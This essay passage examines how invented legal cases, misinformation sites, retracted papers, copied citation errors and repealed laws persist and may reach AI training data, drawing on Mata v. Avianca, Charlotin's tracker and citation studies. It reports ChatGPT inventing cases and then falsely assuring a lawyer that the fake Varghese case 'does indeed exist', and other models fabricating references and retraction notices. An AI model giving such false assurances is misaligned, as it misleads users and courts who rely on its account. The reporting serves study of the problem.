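The proportion of these pages that ends up in training corpora is unknown, and the figures for views and shares do not measure it. Videos can enter a text corpus only through captions, transcripts or articles about them. Websites are easier for a crawler to collect, and an address that belonged to a restaurant for ten years is unlikely to be on a blocklist. Removing duplicates would eliminate many identical copies of an article but could miss rewritten ones. Some pages also disappear before a crawler reaches them, since Australia's domain authority had already suspended several of the addresses Pickr found.

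Researchers could measure the proportion by looking up a list of such addresses in a recent open corpus. They would need to check each page's date, because the same address may also have hosted genuine menus or removal prices for years. Pickr's *Google set to fix scourge of misinformation searches* mentions a list of well over 100 addresses, which would be a reasonable place to start.

Peters's list has had more time to reach a corpus. Project Gutenberg, which offers free old books online, released the 1877 edition in 2018. A crawler that collects this edition gets the invented laws and McCormick's defence of them, but not Trumbull's book.

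AI systems have repeated invented rules, though the clearest documented case does not concern the over-60s curfew. Pickr reports that Google's AI Overviews presented as news a rule that Australian drivers must keep their headlights on at all times. Pickr also asked ChatGPT a question based on the fake sites, and ChatGPT repeated the false information and cited only those sites. Bing, Claude, DuckDuckGo and Perplexity also repeated misinformation. Pickr does not give the question, so it is unclear which rule was involved, and all these systems have changed since. Waugh says that the false British stories about licences and pensions also appeared in AI Overviews, but does not quote an answer. None of these accounts includes a chatbot's answer stating the curfew.

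ChatGPT cited the pages, which shows that it had retrieved them, and the headline-chasing sites were too new for most models to have been trained on them. Retrieval can also bring in corrections. In a trial by Full Fact, some chatbots stopped repeating false stories once its fact-checks were online.

False claims can also spread from language models to social media. In October 2025, Facebook users warned each other that drinking water while driving had become illegal across Australia. Wise found that some of these posts seemed to be based on wrong AI answers in search engines. Each such post presents the claim under a person's name, and a friend who reads it has no sign that it came from an AI.

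## Nonexistent cases and statutes in court and government documents

A lawyer can also sign and file a court document containing false legal claims from a chatbot, and a judge may then reprint those claims. This happened in 2023 with *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a case that ChatGPT invented.

### Varghese v. China Southern Airlines

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm did not subscribe to Westlaw or Lexis, the two main databases of American law, and the service it used gave him only limited access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super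 search engine".

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel reconstructed what happened from the chat history. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and it did so without citing a case. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and "more cases", and ChatGPT made them up. Schwartz could not find the full text of *Varghese*, but he did not tell the court. When he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it answered that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

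Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases either, so the court ordered Mata's side to produce copies. The order, dated 11 April 2023, listed six invented cases by name and citation, in the same form as real ones, because nobody had yet admitted they were fake. Schwartz responded with excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

The *Varghese* excerpt looked like a 2019 decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. It named three real judges, but its docket number and Federal Reporter citation belonged to two other cases. It began with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then switched to a complaint by Anish Varghese, who was denied boarding on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish".

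Four of the other authorities the excerpt cited do not exist, and two combine a real case name with a false citation. Others are real decisions that do not contain the quoted words or are unrelated to the point they were cited for. *Petersen v. Iran Air*, another case ChatGPT invented, cited itself as precedent.

Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, his firm, and a colleague who had signed the papers. He also ordered them to write to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He attached the *Varghese* excerpt to his own opinion and watermarked it with a warning not to cite or quote it as legal authority.

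Even people who knew the cases were fake could repeat them by accident. The lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm listed three of the invented cases in the table of authorities of their own brief, then noticed and corrected the mistake.

### What Westlaw and Lexis did with it

Castel issued his opinion on 22 June 2023, and a law librarian at the University of North Carolina repeatedly checked Westlaw and Lexis that night to see how they would handle it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), both databases at first included the full text of *Varghese* and turned its citations into live links. Within a few days, both companies had replaced the text with a picture of the fake opinion and added a notice. Readers can still view the fake opinion, but they can't search its text or click its citations.

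Westlaw and Lexis now leave invented citations in the text of judges' opinions, because they are part of the official record, but try not to link them to anything. Westlaw also adds an editor's note at the top of the page about "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools", usually a day or two after the opinion appears. In June 2026, Lexis was changing its notice and planned to say which kind of error each citation contains. Both have sometimes linked an invented case to the real case printed at the same volume and page, which could make the invented case look real.

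On 5 June 2026, Lexis had notices on 889 opinions and Westlaw on 797. In most of these opinions, the judge criticises or punishes the person who filed the invented citation, so the counts do not show that hundreds of judges relied on invented law.

The librarian also checked how often later courts had cited *Varghese*, using the databases' citators, which record whether a court decision is still good law and who has cited it. Later courts had cited Castel's own opinion 289 times by Lexis's count and 265 times by Westlaw's. Only one court, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, had cited *Varghese*, and it did so as a warning. In that case, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 over an AI-written brief.

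This is a good result, but *Varghese* is probably the most famous fake case in the world. Lawyers have read about it in the news and heard about it in training courses. An invented case that appears once in an obscure ruling lacks that publicity, so keeping it from being mistaken for a real case depends much more on the notice and the missing link.

Those protections also exist only in two subscription services. The federal courts in Connecticut and New Hampshire both host free copies of Castel's opinion, which web crawlers can reach. The software that extracts text from the PDF might skip the appendix containing the fake *Varghese* opinion, or it might extract the fake opinion without its watermark.

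### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began a public database of these cases in 2025 to find out whether they were really a problem. He records court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, including nonexistent cases and false quotations. He had found 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), an article in the American Bar Association's magazine. They come from dozens of countries, but his coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to search.

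Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. A little over halfway through the fourth, he had counted 117, a pace that would give about 200 for the quarter. The final number will probably be higher, since recent rulings take time to reach him.

Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," and he attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. He was still finding about four cases a day in the third quarter.

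Liu and colleagues, the Princeton group that tested successive ChatGPT models, take the opposite view. They found more than 1,000 filings with invented citations and concluded that the problem is "not yet self-correcting". They argue that AI makes legal documents cheaper to write, so people will probably file more of them, and the total number of false citations could rise even if each document contains fewer. Newer models also cite less famous cases, which take longer to check.

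The disagreement is partly about dates. The Princeton group's list incorporates Charlotin's data, so the two counts are not independent. The group's graph also shows a running total, which cannot go down. Cases were still increasing quickly in late 2025, when the newest model in the group's tests came out. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025), found 114 American cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database, covering rulings up to 7 October 2025. Elrod found 239 such cases in the database on 18 February 2026 and wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". She was right about the preceding months, but Charlotin's later figures suggest that the number of detected cases peaked soon afterwards.

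Rulings also lag behind filings. Nearly four months passed between Schwartz's brief and Castel's opinion, and about five months between the brief and the ruling in *Fletcher*. The decline during 2026 therefore partly reflects what people filed in late 2025 and early 2026.

The librarian at UNC Law Library points out that these counts include only people who got caught and whose judge wrote about it. A falling count could mean that lawyers file fewer fabrications, that judges have stopped writing about them, or that the errors have become harder to notice. Elrod reports that courts now often see false quotations and false holdings attributed to real cases, which can't be caught just by checking that the case exists.

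There is no agreed count of the cases that courts have detected. In early June 2026, Charlotin had counted 1,058 American cases, about a third more than the number of opinions with a Westlaw notice. The Lexis count fell between the two. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's list reached 100 entries in October, including suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, recalls that he knew of only two or three cases in February 2025 and wrongly expected better technology to end the problem by now.

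Most people who get caught have no lawyer. They account for about 60% of Charlotin's American cases and 64% of Lee's British entries. Among the American law firms that Pfefferkorn examined, 90% were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. She did not compare this with how much litigation small firms handle, so the figure does not prove that their lawyers make more mistakes. But small firms and people without lawyers are less likely to pay for a full legal database (Schwartz's firm did not), which makes it harder for them to check what a chatbot has told them.

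### Prosecutors, legislators and consultants

Court filings get more scrutiny than most legal writing because an opponent has a reason to attack them. An official's internal record or a consultant's report may have no reader with that motive.

*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2 November 2026) describes a boy's legal challenge to the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales. The boy was challenging the service's decision to continue prosecuting him for an offence he had allegedly committed at the age of 11. A senior prosecutor's written record of that decision referred three times to a 2024 case, *R v J*, that does not exist. The prosecutor said that the citation was a mistake and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she had drawn from *R v J* were not in *R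 v JTB* either.

The judges called this "unsatisfactory" but ruled that it did not affect the result, because they found none of the principles wrong in law. The boy's lawyer accepted that several were uncontroversial. An invented case can therefore be cited for a correct statement of law, and someone who already knows the law may have no reason to look the case up. The name *R v J* would not have raised suspicion, since English courts often replace a child's name with an initial. The judges did not explain how the citation got into the record, so it may not have come from AI.

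AI was certainly responsible for an earlier error. In July 2026 the service admitted that it had put AI-invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reported two invented cases. The mistake came to light before the hearing, and the judge said it did not affect the judgment.

Members of the European Parliament have also submitted AI-written amendments that cite nonexistent laws, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*. Officials are worried about a sharp rise in AI-written amendments. The Parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, described a member who had received wrong legal advice from an AI tool. The Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove the advice wrong. Members do not have to disclose when they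 use AI to write an amendment, though staff have had to label such work since 2024.

Charlotin (2026), in *AI & Law Stuff*, quotes a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that the Parliament's translators had come across some of the nonexistent laws. They translate bills and amendments into 24 languages, so a false reference they missed could appear in every version. Software that removes duplicate pages from a training corpus would probably keep all the versions because the words differ. Neither account names the laws or the amendments, so outsiders cannot check whether any of the references reached a published text.

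At least one invented statement about the law has appeared on a government website. In 2025 a report on Australia's welfare system, written by the consultancy Deloitte for the federal government, included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The department that commissioned the report put it online and later replaced it with a corrected version. A crawler that visited before the correction would have collected the false quotation from an official address with no warning attached.

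### From a model to the record and back

These cases suggest a loop in which false material generated by one model becomes a source for another. Some steps are well documented, while others are only inferred.

1. A model invents an authority. This is documented. Schwartz and his colleagues admitted that ChatGPT had generated six of the decisions they cited, and the court had the chat history.
2. A person files it or puts it in an official document. This is documented too, in most detail by Charlotin's database.
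3. A court or agency publishes it. This is documented, although courts usually publish an invented authority in order to expose it. Charlotin's database also includes errors that judges themselves introduced.
4. A developer's software collects the publication for training, or a search system retrieves it. This is inferred. It is likely for a document on a free website, and *Pile of Law* shows that researchers do assemble court opinions as training text.
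5. A later model presents the invented authority as real because of that publication. This is also inferred. None of the courts, trackers or studies described here traced a model's answer back to such a document.

In *Fletcher*, a court came close to testing the last two steps, because the lawyer's excuse relied on a similar process. Her brief contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. She said she had trusted "publicly available versions of the cases" and named six services. If that had been true, the false quotations would already have been in public legal databases, and she would have copied them from there.

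Elrod and her colleagues found no case summaries on Google Scholar that could have misled anyone. CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw did have summaries, but none contained the false quotations. The other two services were AI products. The court concluded that the lawyer had used AI to write most or all of the brief. The quotations were almost certainly invented rather than copied from a public database. However, the judges were checking the lawyer's honesty and looked only at the cases in one brief.

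This loop is unlikely to make a model treat *Varghese* as a real case, because Castel's opinion explains at length that it is fake, and so do most of the articles and rulings that mention it. A model trained on many of these texts should associate the name with invented citations. The Deloitte quotation and the order of 11 April 2023 carry more risk, because nothing in either document shows that the authority was false. The same is true of every invented citation that nobody has caught. PACER's charges probably keep many American filings out of training data.

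In a data void, a single document can strongly influence a model's answers. Charlotin gives an example from France, where the government seemed likely to adopt a budget by ordinance, without the usual vote in parliament. It was unclear whether the Council of State or the Constitutional Council would have the power to review it. Most of the scholarly debate was in paywalled journals, but a well-known constitutional lawyer, Denys de Béchillon, had written a free blog post arguing for the Council of State. When Charlotin asked AI models the question, they relied heavily on that post. Some gave its conclusion as the answer, while others, especially when he asked in French, described the question as still open. They often also cited a rival post but made little use of it.

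De Béchillon was giving an honest opinion on an unsettled question, not inventing law. But Charlotin adds that a government's explanatory notes could have an even stronger effect on models trained to prefer authoritative sources. That preference would help against a site like GK Spatios, but it would give extra weight to an invented quotation in a report on a government website.

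## How citation errors and retracted findings persist in science

No published study seems to have followed an invented court case from a filing into a model's answer, but researchers have followed errors from one scientific paper to the next for decades. Each paper lists its sources, and databases such as PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, help researchers find the papers that cite it. Researchers can use these records to estimate how often authors check what they cite and to see what authors do after a journal withdraws a paper.

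### Copied misprints

A scientific reference usually gives a journal, volume, first page and year, and authors sometimes mistype the numbers. If many papers contain the same odd mistake, most of their authors probably copied it. In *Read before you cite!* (2002), Simkin and Roychowdhury used repeated misprints to estimate how many authors consult the papers they cite. Their main example was a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

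The simplest estimate divides 45 by 196. It assumes that the 151 authors who repeated an existing misprint copied the reference, and that the other 45 all looked at the original, which gives 23%. But people can also introduce a new misprint while copying, so some of the 45 may never have looked either. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore modelled the process. In their model, each new author finds the paper in an earlier author's reference list. With probability R, the author takes the details from the original, and otherwise copies them from the list. Either way, there is a small chance of a new misprint. If N is the number of citations, T the number with a misprint and D the number of different misprints, then:

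R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D)

For the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper, R is 0.22, almost the same as the simple estimate. The two are close because authors copied a typical misprint about 3.4 times and had no reason to copy a wrong reference more often than a right one. Each reference taken from the original should therefore have produced about 3.4 copies too, so roughly one reference in 4.4 would have been taken from the original.

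In *Theory of citing* (2011), the same authors applied the method to 12 famous papers, mostly in physics, and got estimates of R from 11% to 58%. Assuming R was the same for all 12, they estimated from simulations that it was about 20%, and very probably below 34%.

An author who copies a reference may still have read the paper. A physicist, for example, might read it in a library and later copy the reference from a colleague's list to save typing. Simkin and Roychowdhury acknowledged that they could not rule this out, but argued that not reading was the simpler explanation. That argument is weak, and it is safer to treat their figure as the share of authors who took the reference from the original or a reliable database, which may be well below the share who read the paper.

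They had better answers to other objections. Some authors had repeated their own earlier misprints, and allowing for this raised the simple estimate for the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper from 23% to 29%. Critics pointed out that two people can make the same slip by chance. The 2002 paper put that chance at one in 10,000, which is far too low, since there are only 36 ways to change one digit of a four-digit number. The later paper counts over fifty likely misprints for a typical reference. A misprint with a one-in-fifty chance should have appeared about four times among the 196, but one appeared 78 times. The database had also introduced some errors. Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 apparent misprints against the articles, where 16 of the references were correct.

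Authors copy misquotations from one another, which can do more harm than copying a wrong page number. *Theory of citing* describes an earlier study of a passage from a book by Ortega, which two researchers named Cole had misquoted in three places. Seven later papers cited the Coles and also quoted the passage, and six of them repeated all three errors. According to that study, the passage lost its original meaning in the process.

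Copying references may also help make papers famous. Of about 18,500 papers that the journal *Physical Review D* published between 1975 and 1994, 44 had at least 500 citations. Simkin and Roychowdhury got the same number from a model in which each author cites five random papers and copies each reference in those papers with 14% probability. They chose these values to fit the data, so the match shows only that copying could produce such differences in citation counts. Even so, far fewer than 500 people may have checked a paper with 500 citations.

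### How a doubtful claim gains authority

A claim can gain authority in a similar way when authors cite each other for it without returning to the evidence. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one such claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. Greenberg searched PubMed for every English-language paper that discussed this belief and found 242, with 675 citations between them. He classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and a colleague checked his work on 17% of the papers.

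Greenberg compared ten papers that had looked for the protein or related molecules in patients' muscle. Four supported the claim, but they all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to the ten.

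Distrust of a rival laboratory does not explain this, because the laboratory behind the four supportive papers had also written two of the critical ones. Its members never cited one of those two again, although they cited other experimental papers on the subject 104 times.

Reviews, which summarise other people's research, did much to spread the claim. Greenberg counted about 220,600 citation paths, which are chains in which one paper cites a second, the second cites a third, and so on. Of these paths, 95% ran through four reviews by a single research group. The total exaggerates the claim's spread, because one new citation can create hundreds of paths. But supportive citations also rose sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, to 636, while critical ones reached only 21.

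Some authors also changed what their sources had said. One early paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it while stating as fact that the deposits come first. Greenberg found 37 citations supporting this claim about timing, nine of them to papers that did not discuss it. Another paper had found neither the protein nor its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation.

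Greenberg tested whether selective citation mattered by simulating a network in which authors who supported the claim also cited the critical papers available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then ranked among the authorities, by the same mathematical measure that had excluded them before. He thinks many authors may not have known about these papers, because no review mentioned them. Researchers also had a reason to accept the prevailing view, since funders want a strong hypothesis based on published work. Greenberg obtained nine funded grant proposals through a freedom of information request, and eight contained selective or distorted citations.

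Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true, and one example cannot show how common the pattern is. But researchers have since used a similar method on claims about irrigation, food and water, in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025). They traced each chain of citations to its end and counted how many ended at a document that gave no source or did not make the claim.

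### A letter about opioids

In other cases, the original statement is true, or nearly so, but later authors make it false by leaving out its limits. In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, who had checked the files of 39,946 hospital patients. Of these, 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Porter and Jick found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in "medical patients with no history of addiction". They did not explain how they had looked for addiction or discuss people who take opioids at home for months.

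Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017. Eleven other letters from the same journal and period had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently assessed each citation. They found that 439 (72.2%) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the patients in the letter were in hospital. One citation quoted by CBS News described a group of pain patients as "literally at no risk for addiction".

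Citations of the letter rose considerably after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995. Leung and colleagues believe these citations contributed to the opioid crisis in North America by making doctors less worried about addiction. Citation counts cannot establish this, because they do not show what doctors read or why they prescribed opioids. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, doubt that the letter by itself had a profound effect on care, though they agree that authors misused it.

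In 2017, 37 years after publication, the journal added an editor's note warning that authors had cited the letter "heavily and uncritically". By then, supportive citations had become much less common.

### How often papers misreport their sources

Greenberg and Leung et al. chose striking cases. To measure how often ordinary papers misreport their sources, researchers sample references and compare each claim with the source it cites. In these studies, a "quotation" is any statement an author attributes to a source, including a paraphrase. In a major error, the source doesn't support the claim at all. For example, one paper stated that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that did not mention the condition. A minor error gets a detail wrong, such as reporting 42 patients when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

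In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong and that 11.9% of all quotations were seriously wrong. Their *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and gave lower estimates, with 16.9% wrong and 8.0% seriously wrong.

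The lower figure reflects a change in counting and is not evidence that authors have become more careful. Many studies had divided errors by the number of references, although a paper often cites the same reference more than once. A paper that has 100 references, cites them 156 times and makes 20 errors has an error rate of 20% per reference but about 13% per quotation. For the update, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations wherever a study had not reported it. When they applied the same correction to their original 28 studies, the rate fell to 17.0%. They found no trend in the error rate for quotations published from 1984 to 2022. In *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (2017), Mogull made a similar correction and arrived at 14.5%.

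Error rates vary so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Checkers also have to use their judgement, although they mostly agreed with each other in the seven studies that measured agreement. The average is still good evidence that misreporting is common. Almost all of these quotations are too old for chatbots to have caused the errors.

Language models learn from this literature too. Olmo 3's training text included many academic PDFs, so it probably contained a great many claims that their cited sources do not support. Some of these claims may still be true, because an author can cite the wrong paper for a true statement. But a model trained only on the citing paper lacks the information needed to distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones.

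### What happens after a retraction

A journal retracts a paper when it withdraws its support for the work, usually because someone has found serious errors or misconduct. The paper normally stays online, labeled as retracted, and the journal publishes a separate notice, ideally with the reasons. PubMed then marks its record of the paper as retracted and links to the notice. According to the Illinois News Bureau, some tools use this information to add warnings to researchers' personal reference libraries. The reference manager Zotero has a similar feature.

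Retraction notices don't reach every copy of a paper. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* (2023) reports that about 82% of the official versions in its sample were clearly labeled as retracted, but copies in university archives and elsewhere may not be. About 56% of the retractions came with little or no explanation, and 76 of the 120 papers were still being cited at least a year after retraction.

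According to the magazine Lab Manager, Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Illinois, led a study of citations to a retracted paper. The paper reported a 2005 clinical trial in which omega-3 fatty acids seemed to reduce inflammation in people with chronic lung disease. The journal retracted it in 2008 because the data were false, but citations increased afterwards. Schneider's team could read the surrounding text for 112 of the later citations, and 96% of those did not mention the retraction.

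The team also looked at 161 papers that cited those papers and found that 23 relied on information from the retracted trial without citing it directly. Checking the reference lists of those 23 papers for retractions would not have revealed the trial.

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, searched about two million open-access articles for sentences that cited any of the 7,813 papers PubMed listed as retracted in August 2020. They found 13,252 such sentences in articles published after the year of the retraction, and only 722 of them, or 5.4%, acknowledged it. Some authors had little chance to do so, because a medical journal can take more than seven months to publish an article. An author whose article appeared in January may have submitted it before a retraction in December. Publication delays cannot explain most of the missing acknowledgments, however, because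 authors continue to cite some retracted papers for more than ten years.

Hsiao and Schneider also collected the results of earlier studies, which show much more awareness of a few notorious papers:

| Retracted work | Later citations examined | Acknowledged the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| 265 biomedical papers | 4,917 | 4.15% |
| 81 dentistry papers | 685 | 5.4% |
| Papers by the heart researcher John Darsee | 298 | 5.7% |
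| Two papers on Covid-19 | 200 | 47.5% |
| Andrew Wakefield's paper on vaccines and autism, 2011–2018 | 502 | 71.7% |

Wakefield's paper, published in 1998 and fully retracted in 2010, wrongly linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. In *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2019) examined 1,153 works that cited the paper and found that most cited it critically. The paper was notorious enough that most authors knew not to rely on it, as lawyers know not to rely on *Varghese*. Even so, many authors writing after 2010 did not mention the retraction.

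Researchers disagree about whether retraction reduces citations. One study that Hsiao and Schneider describe compared equal periods before and after retraction, and citations fell for 240 of 250 papers. But most papers are cited less as they age, so a better test compares retracted papers with similar ones that have no notice against them. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes such a comparison for clinical trials. Citations to both groups peaked about four to five years after publication and then declined at similar rates. The researchers found little evidence that a retraction or other warning made a difference. One reason may be that journals often take years to issue the notice, by which time other authors have already built on the trial.

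### Whether models know about retractions

A language model's training text may therefore repeat a retracted finding many times without mentioning the retraction. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three models that anyone can download, without web access. He chose 161 articles that had received a lot of attention online and had been retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training text ended. He gave each model an article's title and abstract and asked whether the journal had retracted it.

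GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered no for 82% of the articles, Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 for 88%. All three models missed the same 125 articles. These were well-known cases, so the models would probably do worse on obscure ones.

The wording of the prompt may have made the results worse. Thelwall's prompt told the models to answer from the title and abstract, and many answers said only that this text contained no sign of a retraction, so the models may have learned about more retractions than they reported. But when a student pastes in an abstract and asks for a summary without mentioning retraction, the prompt gives the model even less cue to mention one.

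All three models identified the same 14 retracted articles, when chance would have produced less than one such match, so the correct answers were not just lucky guesses. Thelwall also gave the models the full text of about 34,000 articles that journals had not retracted, and only 55 of roughly 49,000 usable answers identified an article as retracted.

Even when models correctly judged whether a paper had been retracted, their explanations were often wrong. Gemma correctly identified a superconductivity paper as retracted but gave data fabrication as a reason, while the official notice says the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing. In another case, a model wrote a detailed retraction notice for a sound mathematics article. The notice alleged plagiarism and named a journal that had not published the article.

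The comparison group accidentally included three retracted articles whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". When the models received the full text of these articles, eight of their nine answers were correct. A retraction label in the prompt helps, but one in the training text may not work as well.

Without a label, the models could not have identified which papers deserved retraction. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors in research methods, they reported errors in most articles from each journal, and Gemma reported them in nearly all the articles. He checked 30 of the articles by hand and found only two where the alleged problem was both serious and plausible.

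All three models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a model with web access can look up an article's status. Thelwall's results show what can happen when a model doesn't check.

### References to papers that do not exist

Published papers contained references to nonexistent articles long before chatbots. The citation data that Simkin and Roychowdhury used for *Physical Review D* listed 24,295 papers, but only 18,560 were real. The other 5,735 were misprinted references that the database had counted as separate papers, and they accounted for about 5% of all the citations. Each misprinted reference was meant for a real paper, which a patient reader could often find.

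Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and searched three scholarly databases for the resulting 69,557 references. The share he could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Many of the models were small, cheap versions, and the best current ones may do much better. The method also overcounts invented references, since a second check of 75 that were supposedly invented found that eight were real.

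Every model did worse when Naser asked for recent work than when he asked for foundational work, which many more training documents are likely to mention. None produced a formal reference unless he asked for one. When at least three models cited the same work, it existed 95.6% of the time, though agreement doesn't show that the work supports the claim.

These figures describe what models write. The rate in published papers should be lower because some authors check their references, but some invented references still get published. Naser describes recent audits of conference proceedings that found them in papers after several expert reviewers had missed them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) mentions a paper that researchers, some of them at Tsinghua University, submitted to the machine-learning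 conference ICLR and withdrew after reviewers spotted AI-generated references.

Neither work gives a rate for published papers. Calculating one would require separating invented references from misprints and from real works that the databases lack, and checking many of them by hand. The count could also grow even if AI invented no more references. If authors still copy references as often as Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated, an invented reference in one paper will eventually appear in others.

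Giving a model web search does not fully solve the problem. Rao and colleagues checked the web addresses that ten search-enabled models and research agents cited. Between 3% and 13% did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. When the researchers gave three models a tool that tests each address, the share of broken addresses in their final answers fell below 1%. The tool does not read the pages, so it cannot detect the older error of citing a real source for a claim that the source does not contain.

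## Repealed and overruled law that stays in circulation

When a legislature repeals a statute or a court overrules an earlier decision, the old text usually stays where readers can find it. Unlike a finding in a retracted paper, the old rule can still be the correct answer to a question about the past.

### How a rule stops being law

A legislature can repeal a statute expressly, by naming it, or by implication, by passing a new rule that is incompatible with it. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), which tests models on such changes, mentions new tax brackets that replace earlier ones without expressly repealing them. An implied repeal is easy to miss because the new law contains no statement that the old rule has ended.

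A legislature can also amend part of a statute and leave the rest. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives a German example. Before 1 January 2025, a tenant objecting to an eviction notice because of hardship had to sign the objection by hand. Since then, an email has been enough.

Overruling is much rarer, at least in the US Supreme Court. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) uses a list of 236 decisions from 1789 to 2025 in which the Court expressly overruled earlier cases, an average of one a year. By comparison, Akarajaradwong and colleagues counted 567 Thai Acts since 2002 that amended or repealed existing statutes, more than 20 a year.

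Congress can also reject a court's reading of a statute by amending the statute, which American lawyers call an override. The earlier decision then no longer describes the law, even though no court has overruled it.

A repealed statute was once valid law, unlike a retracted finding, which was unreliable from the start. The statute often still governs events that happened while it was in force, although *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) notes some exceptions. In one of Prior and colleagues' test questions, a German police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful because the rule that lets police do this did not take effect until that August. A court hearing the case today would need the old text, so deleting it would be a mistake.

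Old decisions cite a great deal of law that has since changed. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 Thai decisions and found that 50.7% cited at least one provision that the legislature had later amended or repealed. Among Supreme Court decisions, 67.1% did. Someone who copies a rule from one of these decisions into an article about current law may be making a false legal claim.

### How citators mark old cases

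American lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, usually Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw or BCite on Bloomberg Law. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) explains that editors at these companies read later decisions and label how each one treats the earlier case. A later court may have overruled the case, criticised it or found that it did not apply to the new facts ("distinguished" it). The service then puts a coloured flag on the earlier case.

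The flags are less consistent than the services' marketing suggests. The law librarian Paul Hellyer examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of the three services had reported negative treatment. According to a 2019 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, all three reported it in only 53. Some of the disagreements were false alarms, but Hellyer read the opinions and found that Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabelled about a third of the real negative treatments, and BCite over two-thirds. His sample excluded any treatment that all three services had missed, so the true error rates are probably higher.

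Citators are particularly weak at flagging legislative overrides because their editors rely mainly on what judges write. When Congress amends a statute to override a case, the case normally gets no flag until a court says that the new wording has displaced it. *Communication Breakdown* (Widiss, 2020) reports an average delay of more than four years. Westlaw red-flags only about 20% of the Supreme Court decisions that Congress has overridden.

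### Why the old text stays online unmarked

A citator's flag is part of a subscription service, so a free copy of an overruled opinion normally has no warning.

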